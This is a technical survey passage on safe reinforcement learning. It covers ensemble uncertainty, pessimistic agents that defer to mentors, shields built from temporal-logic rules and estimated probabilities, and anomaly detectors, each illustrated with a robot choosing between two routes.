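*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) was among the first papers to use such estimates for safety. A small quadrotor and a model car learned to avoid obstacles using camera images. They had to collide with things to learn about collisions, so the aim was to keep those collisions at low speed. An ensemble predicted whether a planned sequence of movements would end in a collision. The team also used dropout, which switches off random units of a network. Engineers normally use dropout only during training, but if it stays on afterwards, repeated passes give different answers, as an ensemble would, with less computation.

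If f is a network's raw output before a logistic function L turns it into a probability, the cautious estimate is

L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f)

The spread is calculated before applying L because L flattens differences near 0 and 1 and would hide disagreement there. For the five networks above, the estimate is 2.6% at λ = 0 and 8.7% at λ = 1, which is just high enough to send the robot along the long route. The planner multiplied this estimate by the square of the speed, so uncertainty made the robot slow down.

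The car trained for about 15 minutes per experiment, with an ensemble of five networks. With λ = 1, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than with λ = 0 and drove about as well, a modest gain from two runs. A more informative control experiment, on a simulated quadrotor, replaced the uncertainty with a constant to check whether extra caution alone would explain the benefit. Small constants didn't improve safety, and a large one improved it but substantially reduced performance. The ensemble therefore provided some information about where to be careful.

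*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) extended this to moving obstacles. In the simulation, a vehicle had to pass a pedestrian. Five recurrent networks, each run 20 times with different dropout masks, predicted the chance of a collision for 11 possible headings. The planner minimised a weighted sum of the predicted chance, its variance and the time to the goal. Early in training, the weight on variance was negative to make the vehicle explore.

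They then changed the observations in ways that had not occurred in training.

| Observations | Total variance of the predictions |
|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 |
| Added noise | 0.82 |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 |
| 20% of observations dropped | 1.93 |
| Position hidden | 2.41 |

The cautious vehicle had fewer collisions than one without the variance penalty in three of the four new conditions, and about as many when observations were dropped. But all four changes affected only the sensor. When the team instead introduced pedestrians who did not make way, the variance did not rise significantly, even though this change in behaviour could well be dangerous. They suggest that such pedestrians may not have differed enough from what the networks had been trained on, since cooperative ones also walk straight when far away, or that dropout underestimated the uncertainty.

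### When the networks agree and are wrong

Networks in an ensemble usually share an architecture, a training method and most of their data, so they may extrapolate in the same way. Suppose one input measures how shiny the floor is, and it was always zero in training. The data then doesn't change the weights attached to that input. If those weights keep their random starting values, the networks' predictions will differ on the patch, but only because of those values. Many training methods, however, also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which pushes unused ones towards zero. All five networks then predict 0.02 however shiny the floor is.

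A penalty on disagreement between the networks can't help with the leaking pipe either, because they have plenty of data for the dry-looking image, so their predictions agree and are correct for the past data.

A further problem arises in models that learn from images, which compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict future latent states. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that in Dreamer, a widely used design, predicted trajectories drifted towards latent states that were common in training. The networks' predictions agreed more and more there, even as they moved further from the real future. Their disagreement still reflected local uncertainty, but not reliably the error that had built up over a long trajectory.

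*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) attributes such failures to calculating uncertainty from the prediction itself. Its model instead learns a doubt value for each predicted state and accumulates it along the imagined trajectory. In tests with four kinds of world model, this doubt rose when the world had changed, while many of the 17 existing measures barely moved or moved the wrong way. The learned doubt value still has to generalise to changes unlike those in its training.

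### An agent that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that considers a countable class of world models, which could include every computable one, instead of relying on a few networks. Each model predicts observations and rewards from the entire history. The agent gives each model a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, and follows the policy whose worst-case return across those models is highest.

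The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe, choose the next action. To decide whether to defer, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates the mentor's expected return under them. It defers if that return exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case return is zero.

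The main theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a model identical to μ except that all rewards are zero forever once E happens. If w(μ_E) is the initial probability of that model, then

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

The proof relies on μ and μ_E making the same predictions until E happens, which keeps the ratio of their probabilities constant until then. The probability of μ is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, so the same is true of μ_E before E. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E therefore remains among the models the agent considers. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or defers.

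For the robot, E could be stepping onto a shiny floor. The class already contains a world in which shiny floors are dangerous, so nobody has to list them as dangerous and no network has to predict that they are. The mentor may still cause E, and after that the theorem no longer applies to E.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The true environment must be in the class.
- E must be simple enough for the class to contain μ_E as well.
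- Real rewards must stay above some positive minimum, so that zero is worse than anything the agent has experienced. This one matters for performance and not for safety.

The most important assumption is that the true model is in the agent's class of models. Five networks that all predict 0.02 violate it when the true rate is 0.4. Including every computable model makes the assumption mild, but then nobody can carry out the calculation. Planning is infeasible even with a small class, because the algorithm in the paper's appendix examines every possible future up to a horizon. For γ = 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, which gives more than 10⁴⁹⁵ futures with two actions, two observations and three rewards. The algorithm also picks the worst model anew at every step, as in a rectangular robust MDP, although the definition fixes one model for the whole future.

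### Does pessimism freeze the agent?

Nearly every situation is new in some respect, and nearly every action ends badly in some model. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999, and an agent that takes so many models seriously may find no action acceptable. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen wrote that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism known to be safe (michaelcohen, 2020). Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, doubted that one method could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other techniques.

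A mentor is the main remedy for the excessive caution that pessimism can cause. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected return eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In their example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward ½, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

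However, the proof gives no time limit, and someone has to take the risks that the agent avoids. The robot would need data from 36 trips without a fall to be 95% confident that the patch's fall rate is below 8%. It won't make those trips, so the mentor must, and at the true rate of 40% the mentor would soon fall.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that in general any algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, both the rate of questions and the gap between the agent's performance and the mentor's approach zero as the task gets longer.

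*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst case with an ordinary Bayesian average. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow for a reward as low as −L. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. If L is 1,000, a 1% chance of permanent disaster lowers its expected reward from 1 to about −9. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever this value is −1 or less, and also at random times to learn what the mentors know.

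They prove a similar safety result and also a rate of learning, which the earlier paper does not. Over T steps, the number of steps on which the agent is clearly worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). But the mentors have to act often for a long time. Under the theorem's schedule with γ = 0.99, random exploration alone gives them about 70% of the steps around step one million, and this share falls to 10% only after about 50 billion steps.

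*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post, suggests a more practical version in which an adversary trains a world model to give the agent low rewards while fitting the data almost as well as the best model. The agent then trains inside that model. To avoid excessive caution, the post proposes being pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether a statement is a lie, and using complexity penalties to exclude far-fetched disasters. For the robot, this could mean pessimism about falls but not about the colour of the walls. The designers would then have to know which questions matter, a requirement the original theorem was meant to remove.

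The post adds that an overly pessimistic agent at least fails gracefully. This holds for a robot that can wait in a corridor or take the long route, but less so for a car on a motorway, where stopping can itself be dangerous, as Lütjens and colleagues point out.

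## Shielding: blocking actions that break a stated rule

A pessimistic agent learns what to avoid, so its safety depends on how well it has learned. A shield is a separate component between the policy and the motors. It blocks or replaces any action that could break a rule stated beforehand. Even an untrained policy is safe behind a shield, as long as the shield's description of the world is correct.

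### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed the standard construction in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). In one of their examples, an agent learns to save energy by choosing when to open and close the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

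The designers first write these requirements in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as G for "always" and X for "one step later". Half of the valve rule is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In words, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the next two seconds as well. The method handles safety rules, meaning rules that can only be broken at some definite moment. "Never overflow" is a safety rule, but "eventually reach the goal" is not, because the agent could always reach the goal later.

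Software then translates the rules into an automaton, which reads the situation and the action at every step and enters an error state as soon as a rule is broken. For the valve rule, the automaton has to count the seconds since the last switch.

The designers also supply a safety abstraction, a simplified description of the state that keeps only what the rules need. For the tank, it describes the water level, which rises by 0 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 when it is closed. The abstraction may include changes that never happen, but it must include every change that can.

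The automaton and the abstraction together define a game, which has 602 states for the tank. An imaginary opponent picks any change in level that the abstraction permits, and the controller picks the valve setting. To solve the game, an algorithm first marks the error states as lost. It then also marks as lost every state from which the opponent can force the game into a lost state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The remaining states form the winning region. The shield allows exactly those actions that keep the game in this region.

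The resulting shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 litres, the level could be at most 96 a second later, so checking only the next state would not reveal a problem. But the valve would then have to stay open for two more seconds, and the level could reach 100.

A shield can come before the policy and give it a list of allowed actions, or come after the policy and replace unsafe actions with safe ones. A shield after the policy also works with a policy that was trained without one. If the agent is trained with such a shield, it can receive either a penalty for the unsafe action it proposed or the reward for the action that replaced it. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training, because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

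In tests by Alshiekh and colleagues, computing a shield took at most two seconds. A simulated car without a shield still hit walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never did and learned faster.

### When the abstraction is wrong

The guarantee holds only while the environment fits the abstraction. If the water level jumped by 10 litres in a second, the game would count as won, because the controller only has to handle behaviour that the abstraction permits. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such cases into a single "paradise state", in which no action can lose. The shield then allows every action, so an event that proves the abstraction wrong also removes the shield's protection, unless the designers treat it as an alarm and add a fallback.

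For the robot with two routes, the rule is never to fall. This kind of shield ignores probabilities, so if the abstraction lists a fall as possible on the short route, the shield blocks that route even on dry floor, where the chance of falling is only 2%. The robot always takes the long route and earns 6. It stays safe if the shiny patch appears on the short route or the pipe leaks, and the shield doesn't need to detect either change. If the designers built the abstraction from a simulator that did not model slipping, the shield would allow the short route, and after the first fall the shield would no longer block anything.

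### Rules that permit some risk

Forbidding every action with any chance of harm often leaves an agent with few actions to choose from, so probabilistic shields allow a limited risk. A common type, the δ-shield, blocks an action if its risk is too far above the lowest risk achievable from the current state, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that this test doesn't limit the total risk, because many small risks can each pass it. A shield that permits up to 5% additional risk per trip would let the robot take the short route every time. Over 100 trips on dry floor, its chance of at least one fall would be 87%. In their power-management experiment, one agent had a 48% chance of reaching a bad state, yet a δ-shield blocked none of its actions, even when the limit was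 1%.

They also prove that no shield of the usual kind can guarantee a limit on the probability of an accident, if that limit is between 0 and 100%, without interfering with some safe policies. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms. Each room offers a harmless action and one that always causes an accident. The limit is 50%, so a safe policy can choose the dangerous action in one room but not in both. When an agent in the left room proposes the dangerous action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right room. If it blocks the action, it interferes with a policy that may be safe. If it allows the action, it has to block the dangerous action in the right room, which interferes with policies that are dangerous only there.

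An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the paths it did not take, so it can exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible on those paths. It keeps within the limit, but in the tests it was about as restrictive as a shield that permits no risk.

As a compromise, Heck and colleagues build a shield from a log of the agent's past choices. They add one choice at a time to the allowed set and keep it only if the total risk stays within the limit. On a large drone-delivery task, an agent that ignored safety had a 91% chance of crashing. With a limit of 5%, a shield that permitted no risk allowed 16% of the agent's choices, while the shield built from a log allowed 26% and its risk reached the 5% limit.

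The shield can also grow while the agent is operating, but it should change only between episodes. If it could change during an episode, it would allow the dangerous action in whichever room the agent entered, making an accident certain.

### Acting on every state that fits the observations

All of these shields require the current state, or at least its label in the abstraction, as input. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) removes this requirement. Its shield tracks the belief support, the set of states consistent with the agent's observations and actions so far. After each step, the shield computes which states the agent could have moved to and deletes those that could not have produced the new observation. It allows an action only if the agent can still avoid harm from the new set, whatever it observes next.

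Keeping track of the set requires only a list of possible transitions. Their probabilities affect neither this tracking nor which sets are safe, as *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) also stresses. A shield against bad states keeps its guarantee if the list includes every real transition, even if it also includes some that never occur. However, such a shield may lead the agent into a dead end where it blocks every action. To guarantee that the agent can also still reach its goal, the list must contain every real transition and no others.

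The shield works well for the invisible film of water. A floor that looks dry could be dry or wet, so the shield blocks the short route. When the pipe leaks, the wet state becomes more probable but the set of possible states stays the same, so the robot remains safe, but it earns a reward of only 6 per trip.

An observation that is impossible under the model is harder to handle. If no state in the model can produce a shiny image, the update leaves an empty set of states. An empty set trivially satisfies the requirement that all its states be safe, so a careless implementation could allow any action. The theorems don't cover this case, because they allow for errors in the transition probabilities but assume that the observation model is correct.

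The number of possible sets can also double with each added state. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps the calculation manageable by using smaller sub-shields, which limit the size of the belief support.

### When the probabilities have to be estimated

A shield that permits some risk requires estimates of how likely each action is to lead to each next state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates these probabilities from data and accounts for the error. For each action in each state, the method counts how often each next state followed and calculates a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for its probability. These intervals define a robust MDP, and the shield requires the agent to keep the rule with at least a chosen probability under the worst model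 consistent with the intervals.

If the robot has fallen k times in n crossings, the upper end u of a 95% interval for the fall rate solves

P(at most k falls in n crossings, if the fall rate is u) = 0.025

With one fall in 50 crossings, u is about 10.6%. If the true rate were that high, 50 crossings would produce at most one fall only 2.5% of the time. With no crossings, the method sets u to 100%.

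Suppose the robot may fall on at most 5% of trips and its designers know that it cannot fall on the long route. The last column of the table gives the largest share of trips on which the robot may take the short route if it chooses at random.

| Crossings of this type of floor | Upper bound on the fall rate | Short route every time | Short route at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, with 1 fall | 10.6% | blocked | up to 47% of trips |
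| 1,000, with 20 falls | 3.1% | allowed | up to 100% |
| None | 100% | blocked | up to 5% |

The first two rows have the same estimated fall rate, 2%, and differ only in the amount of data. A shield that relied on the estimate alone would allow the short route in both. In the last row, the robot may still walk onto the unknown floor on one trip in 20, because even if it fell there every time, the overall fall rate would be 5%. At the patch's true fall rate of 40%, it would fall on 2% of trips.

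A shield that uses a point estimate can also allow an unsafe route because it has too little data. If the robot crosses the patch three times, it has a 22% chance of never falling. If it doesn't fall, the estimated fall rate is zero and this shield allows the route. The upper end of the interval is still 71%, so the robust shield blocks the route.

The intervals have to be wider in a large model because the 5% chance of error covers the whole model, not each interval. If the method divided that 5% among 1,000 transitions, the upper bound for 20 falls in 1,000 crossings would rise from 3.1% to about 4.5%.

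### A violation budget for each step

In longer tasks, the shield carries a violation budget from step to step. This is the probability of breaking the rule that the agent may still incur. To calculate it, the method first needs a bound β(s) on the risk that the agent can't avoid from state s. This bound is 1 if the rule is already broken, and otherwise it is at least

min over a of max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) β(s′)

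where 𝒫(s, a) contains all the probabilities that fit the intervals. The agent begins with a budget equal to the overall limit. At each step it chooses an action and also a budget v(s′) for every possible next state, which can't be lower than β(s′). If its current budget is y, the shield allows the choice only if

max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′) ≤ y

If the agent randomises, the left-hand side is an average over its possible choices.

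Suppose the robot makes two trips. The probability of falling on the short route has an upper bound of 3.1% per trip, and the probability of falling at all may be at most 5%. If the robot takes the short route first and doesn't fall, the probability of falling on the second trip may be at most (0.05 − 0.031) / 0.969, or about 2%. It may therefore take the short route on the second trip with a probability of at most 63%. If it takes the long route first, it keeps the full 5% and may take the short route on the second trip with certainty.

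The budgets also solve the two-room problem. The agent has to divide its 50% between the rooms before the coin toss, which commits it to a plan that the shield can enforce without guesswork. If the agent gives the left room a budget of 1 and the right room a budget of 0, the shield allows the dangerous action on the left and blocks it on the right. An agent that plans to take that action only on the right can swap the budgets.

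### What the theorems guarantee

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys the shield stays within the limit under every model in the intervals, and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one permitted choice. They assume that the abstraction has finitely many states and that β in the starting state does not exceed the limit. The guarantee also holds in the real environment, during and after training, if the intervals contain the true probabilities. In their tests, the method ensures that they do with at least 95% confidence.

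Another theorem guarantees that for every safe policy, some policy that obeys the shield earns almost as much reward, and exactly as much if β is calculated exactly. The theorem requires that β in the starting state be strictly below the limit, that rewards be bounded, and that each sequence of labels and actions correspond to only one sequence of real states. The last condition fails if the abstraction gives dry and shiny floor the same label. A policy that took the short route only on dry floor might be safe, but the shield could not verify this from the labels.

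When the probabilities come from data, the possible loss of reward also depends on how far the models in the intervals are from the truth. The bound on this loss is loose. For example, if γ is 0.99, some policy beats the safety limit by two percentage points in the worst case, and the probabilities are off by at most 0.001, then the bound is about 97% of the largest possible loss, even without its other error terms. The bound shrinks to zero with enough data if β is exact.

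The team tested the method in three environments (media streaming, a grid with bombs, and Pacman), each in two variants. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state and trained with three random seeds. Shields based on point estimates often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, although the agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met the safety level whenever the team could build them. With too few samples, as in a slippery version of Pacman, the intervals were so wide that no policy could satisfy the limit, so the team could not build a shield.

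Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes per seed, so it's a rough check. An agent that broke its rule in 10% of episodes would complete all 15 without a violation about one time in five. The safety guarantee comes from the proof, not these tests. The method also needs a simulator that can sample every action in every state of the abstraction, and no such simulator is available for a floor that nobody anticipated.

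### Why zero falls never prove that falls are impossible

So far, the designers have known that the robot cannot fall on the long route. Without that knowledge, they need evidence about the long route too. After n crossings without a fall, the upper bound on the fall rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. The robot needs 72 crossings without a fall to bring the bound below 5%. Until then, if the short route has no better record, neither route meets the limit and the designers can't build a shield.

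Even a very small upper bound on the fall rate can be a problem in a long task. After 1,000 crossings without a fall, the bound is 0.37% per crossing. If the rate were that high, the robot would have a 97.5% chance of falling at least once in the next 1,000 crossings. A limit on the chance of ever falling would therefore rule out most long tasks, however good the robot's record.

The usual solution is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the lower bounds for the outcomes already observed add up to more than one minus this minimum, any other outcome would have a probability below the minimum, so the method rules it out. With a minimum of 1%, the robot needs 368 crossings without a fall before the method can treat a fall as impossible. These crossings can't confirm the assumption. If the true fall rate were 0.5%, the robot would have a 16% chance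 of completing all 368 without a fall, and the shield would then wrongly treat a fall as impossible.

### The label on the patch

The shield's decision to block the patch depends on the label the abstraction gives it. If shiny floor has its own label, the robot has no crossings under that label, so the upper bound is 100% and the shield blocks the route. If the abstraction labels the patch "floor", the shield applies the 1,000 dry crossings to it, calculates an upper bound of 3.1% and allows the route. The robot then falls on 40% of trips, eight times the limit. The theorem doesn't apply, because the true fall rate for "floor" is now far outside its interval.

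The same happens with the leak, but a better label can't help there unless the robot has a moisture sensor. A smudge on the lens has the opposite effect. The camera outputs "shiny" and the robot needlessly takes the long way round, which is safe but reduces its reward.

In the early experiments, these labels came directly from the simulator, but on a real robot they would probably come from a neural network that classifies camera images. Like a learned cost model, that network has to extrapolate when the camera shows a shiny floor, and it may well label it "floor". Shields that work directly on learned compressed representations avoid hand-written labels but, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note, generally come with no guarantee for a finite amount of data.

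### Shields that keep learning

A shield can also update its model while the agent acts. The shield in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) adapts to properties such as friction and mass that change between episodes. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) learns transition probabilities during training. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) learns how a continuous system such as a balancing pole moves.

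| Shield | What it infers | How fast | What protects the agent meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | A few numbers that summarise the current dynamics | Within an episode | A safety margin based on recent prediction errors |
| Brorholt and colleagues | The probability of each transition on a known list | Every 1,000 episodes by default | The least dangerous action by current estimates |
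| Goodall and Belardinelli | The next state and its uncertainty | As training data accumulate | A backup controller prepared in advance |

Kwon and colleagues first train a set of basis functions, which are neural networks that predict motion. The shield then approximates the current dynamics as a weighted sum of these networks, fitting the weights to recent transitions by least squares, without retraining. When the agent is near a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and allows a margin for prediction error. Conformal prediction sets the margin so that it would have covered a chosen share of recent errors, here 98%. If no sampled action passes, the agent still takes the one with the best score.

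Their theorem bounds the long-run rate of violations. If the margin fails on a share δ of steps, the rate is at most δ + ε(1 − δ), where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for steps without a safe action. If a safe action is always available, ε is 0 and the bound is δ, which was 2% in the experiments. With the same δ, the bound rises to 11.8% if ε is 0.1, and to 100% if ε is 1, which makes it uninformative.

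Simulated robots trained with gravity, friction and other properties set between 0.3 and 1.7 times their nominal values. They were then tested with more obstacles and with these properties at 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 times nominal. Combined with a safety term in training, the shield balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, even though those methods were given the true values of the properties. The shield increased running time by 5% to 45%.

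This suits the robot with worn feet, because small slips reveal the lower friction before a fall. It is less useful when the robot first steps onto the shiny patch, because its recent steps were all on dry floor and the inferred friction is therefore wrong.

Brorholt and colleagues start with almost no data, so their cautious shield initially rates every action as unsafe and falls back on the least dangerous one. It can't distinguish an action known to be risky from an untried one. The agent therefore takes 5% of its actions at random, ignoring the shield, so that it doesn't get stuck on a few familiar paths. With the default settings, the final policy was unsafe in 0% to 4.5% of episodes in four environments. In the fifth, where an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random, it was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the shield's limit of 5%.

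The number of steps the shield looks ahead can matter just as much. In one environment, an agent chooses between two 100-step roads, one of them dangerous. A shield that looked 75 steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40% of episodes ended badly. A shield that looked 100 steps ahead prevented this entirely.

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same. If it changes, old data delay the shield's response. Suppose the robot's 1,000 dry crossings and its crossings of the patch share the label "floor", and the shield recalculates its interval after every trip. At a fall rate of 40% on the patch, the upper bound passes 5% only after about 47 trips across it, including 19 falls. If the shield updated every 1,000 trips, the robot could fall about 400 times first.

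Goodall and Belardinelli use a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region of states that this controller never leaves. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took it and then handed over to the backup controller. It allows the action only if, with high probability, the system would stay safe and return to the invariant set within a fixed number of steps. If each check has at most a 10⁻⁵ probability of failing, an episode of 2,000 steps is safe with probability at least 98%.

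The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with every prediction. The guarantee requires this uncertainty to be well calibrated and roughly normal. This condition did not hold early in training, and some violations occurred. By the end of training, the shielded agents committed no violations in any of ten environments. However, on a simulated hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller kept the robot upright and the learned policy never acted.

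The Gaussian process is useful in unfamiliar situations because its uncertainty rises to a fixed maximum far from its training data. The predicted region then becomes large, and the shield tends to switch to the backup controller. But this distance is measured in the model's inputs, such as positions and speeds. If shininess is not among them, the model cannot distinguish the patch from any other stretch of floor. The invariant set can fail for the same reason, since a controller that keeps a robot upright on a dry floor may not do so on a slippery one.

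## Anomaly detection: recognising an unfamiliar situation

A shield blocks the shiny patch only if its designers gave shiny floor its own label. An anomaly detector doesn't need that label. It learns from ordinary operation and outputs an anomaly score, which rises as the situation departs from what was normal in training. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Hodge and colleagues explain that any argument that an autonomous system is safe depends on assumed operating conditions, so the system's operators need to know when those conditions no longer hold.

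Researchers mostly compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses.

### Why agents are harder to monitor than image classifiers

An agent's actions influence its later inputs, whereas an image classifier's answers have no effect on the next image. If a smudge on the camera makes the robot turn left, the next frames come from the left-hand corridor. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, note the same effect for the sensor faults in their tests.

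A fault may also show only in a transition. Suppose the robot stands at the 3-metre mark, takes a half-metre step and ends up at 3.8 metres. It has stood at both positions many times and has often taken that step, so only the combination is unusual.

Anomalies can be sensory, changing only the observations, or semantic, changing the dynamics. Nasvytis and colleagues adapted these terms from classification, where a shift can affect the inputs or the labels. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so they use the dynamics instead. A sensory anomaly may also hide part of the state, making the problem partially observable. A detector that scores single observations will flag new dynamics only if they lead the agent into unusual states.

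### Scores for a single observation

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation x lies from the average training observation μ, relative to how much training observations normally vary:

z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training data, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. With one input, z is roughly the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With several inputs, z also accounts for the correlations between them. If the robot leans forward only when it walks fast, a forward lean at a standstill gets a high score, even though leaning forward and standing still are each common.

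This score can detect the patch even if the training data contains no shiny floor, as long as shininess is one of the inputs. Shininess was always zero in training, so its variance is zero and only λ limits how much it can add to the score. With λ = 0.01, a shininess of 1 adds 100 to a score that otherwise averages about 10 for ten inputs.

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) fit a normal distribution for each action to the features in the second-to-last layer of the policy network. They score a state by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest distribution. If the features are normally distributed, a chi-squared table gives the threshold for the squared distance, which is 5.99 for two features and a 5% false alarm rate. Because outliers can distort the mean and covariance, a robust version estimates them from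 the most compact subset of the data.

However, a policy network may discard an input needed to detect the anomaly. If training has pushed the weights for shininess to zero, as in the ensemble that agreed on 2%, the patch produces the same features as dry floor and gets a normal score. The distance also assumes that normal data form a single ellipse. The robot's positions on its two routes form two clusters, and their mean may lie inside a wall. If the position sensor reported that position, the score would be zero.

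Kernel density estimation avoids this assumption. It places a small bump K of width h on each of the n training points xᵢ, which have d dimensions, and adds the bumps up:

p̂(x) = (1 / nhᵈ) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h), z = −log(p̂(x) + ε)

The constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Points between the clusters now get a high score, but the method needs far more data as the number of dimensions grows. If each of eight inputs has ten distinguishable levels, there are 100 million combinations, and 15,000 training steps cover at most 0.015% of them. Many normal observations will then lie far from any training point.

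A third score comes from an autoencoder, which uses one network, f, to compress an observation x and another, g, to rebuild it. The score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − g(f(x))‖². The networks are trained only on normal data, so they should rebuild anything else badly, but a flexible autoencoder sometimes rebuilds unfamiliar inputs well too. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise, to detect unfamiliar actions in offline data. The model detected large perturbations almost perfectly and small ones less reliably.

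If x is a single observation, all these scores miss a delayed reading, because a position from half a second ago is still an ordinary position.

### Scores for a transition

To detect odd transitions, a detector can learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. The most obvious score is the disagreement among an ensemble of M such predictors:

z = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

where ŝₘ is the next state that network m predicts and s̄ is the average prediction. This formula doesn't contain the state that actually follows. If the rubber on the robot's feet wears smooth, the networks still agree about a familiar step on a familiar floor, so the score stays low however far the robot slides.

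The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the predictions with what happened. Each network samples several possible next states ŝ, and the score is the error of the closest sample:

z = min ‖s′ − ŝ‖²

Taking the minimum keeps ordinary bad luck from raising an alarm, because if the model has learned that falls happen now and then, some sample should resemble a fall. But it also makes the score insensitive to how often familiar events happen. The score is high when feet slide further than before on every step, but may stay low when they only slip more often, because each slip resembles one the model already predicts. It may also stay low when falls become more frequent after the pipe leaks.

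Danesh and Fern predict several steps ahead instead of one. Slow faults, such as a drifting sensor, may become visible only over a longer horizon, but a detector that compares the current observation with a prediction made 20 steps earlier can't respond to a new fault in less than 20 steps. Danesh and Fern also exclude faults that make the agent crash almost at once, because those are trivial to detect and the aim is to raise an alarm before the crash.

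### Scores for a stretch of time

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from 1954, collects weak evidence over time. It takes some error signal eₜ, subtracts its normal mean v and a slack k, and adds up what is left:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − v − k)

Let eₜ be 1 if the robot falls on trip t and 0 otherwise. With v = 0.02 and k = 0.1, a fall adds 0.88 to g and a safe trip subtracts 0.12. The alarm goes off when g exceeds 2, which takes at least three falls. After the leak, this happens after about eight trips on average. On a dry floor, a false alarm occurs once in several thousand trips. A brief fault may end before g exceeds 2.

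Nasvytis and colleagues built a detector, DEXTER, for faults that persist from step to step. It takes the last ten values of each input and calculates several hundred statistics from them, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores the result. The forest consists of trees that split the data at random points, and a window is suspicious if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. DEXTER averages the scores over all inputs. A version called DEXTER+C adds a CUSUM, with a threshold that aims for a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes. (As printed, the calibration omits the reset to zero that the detector uses in operation, so the true rate would be higher.)

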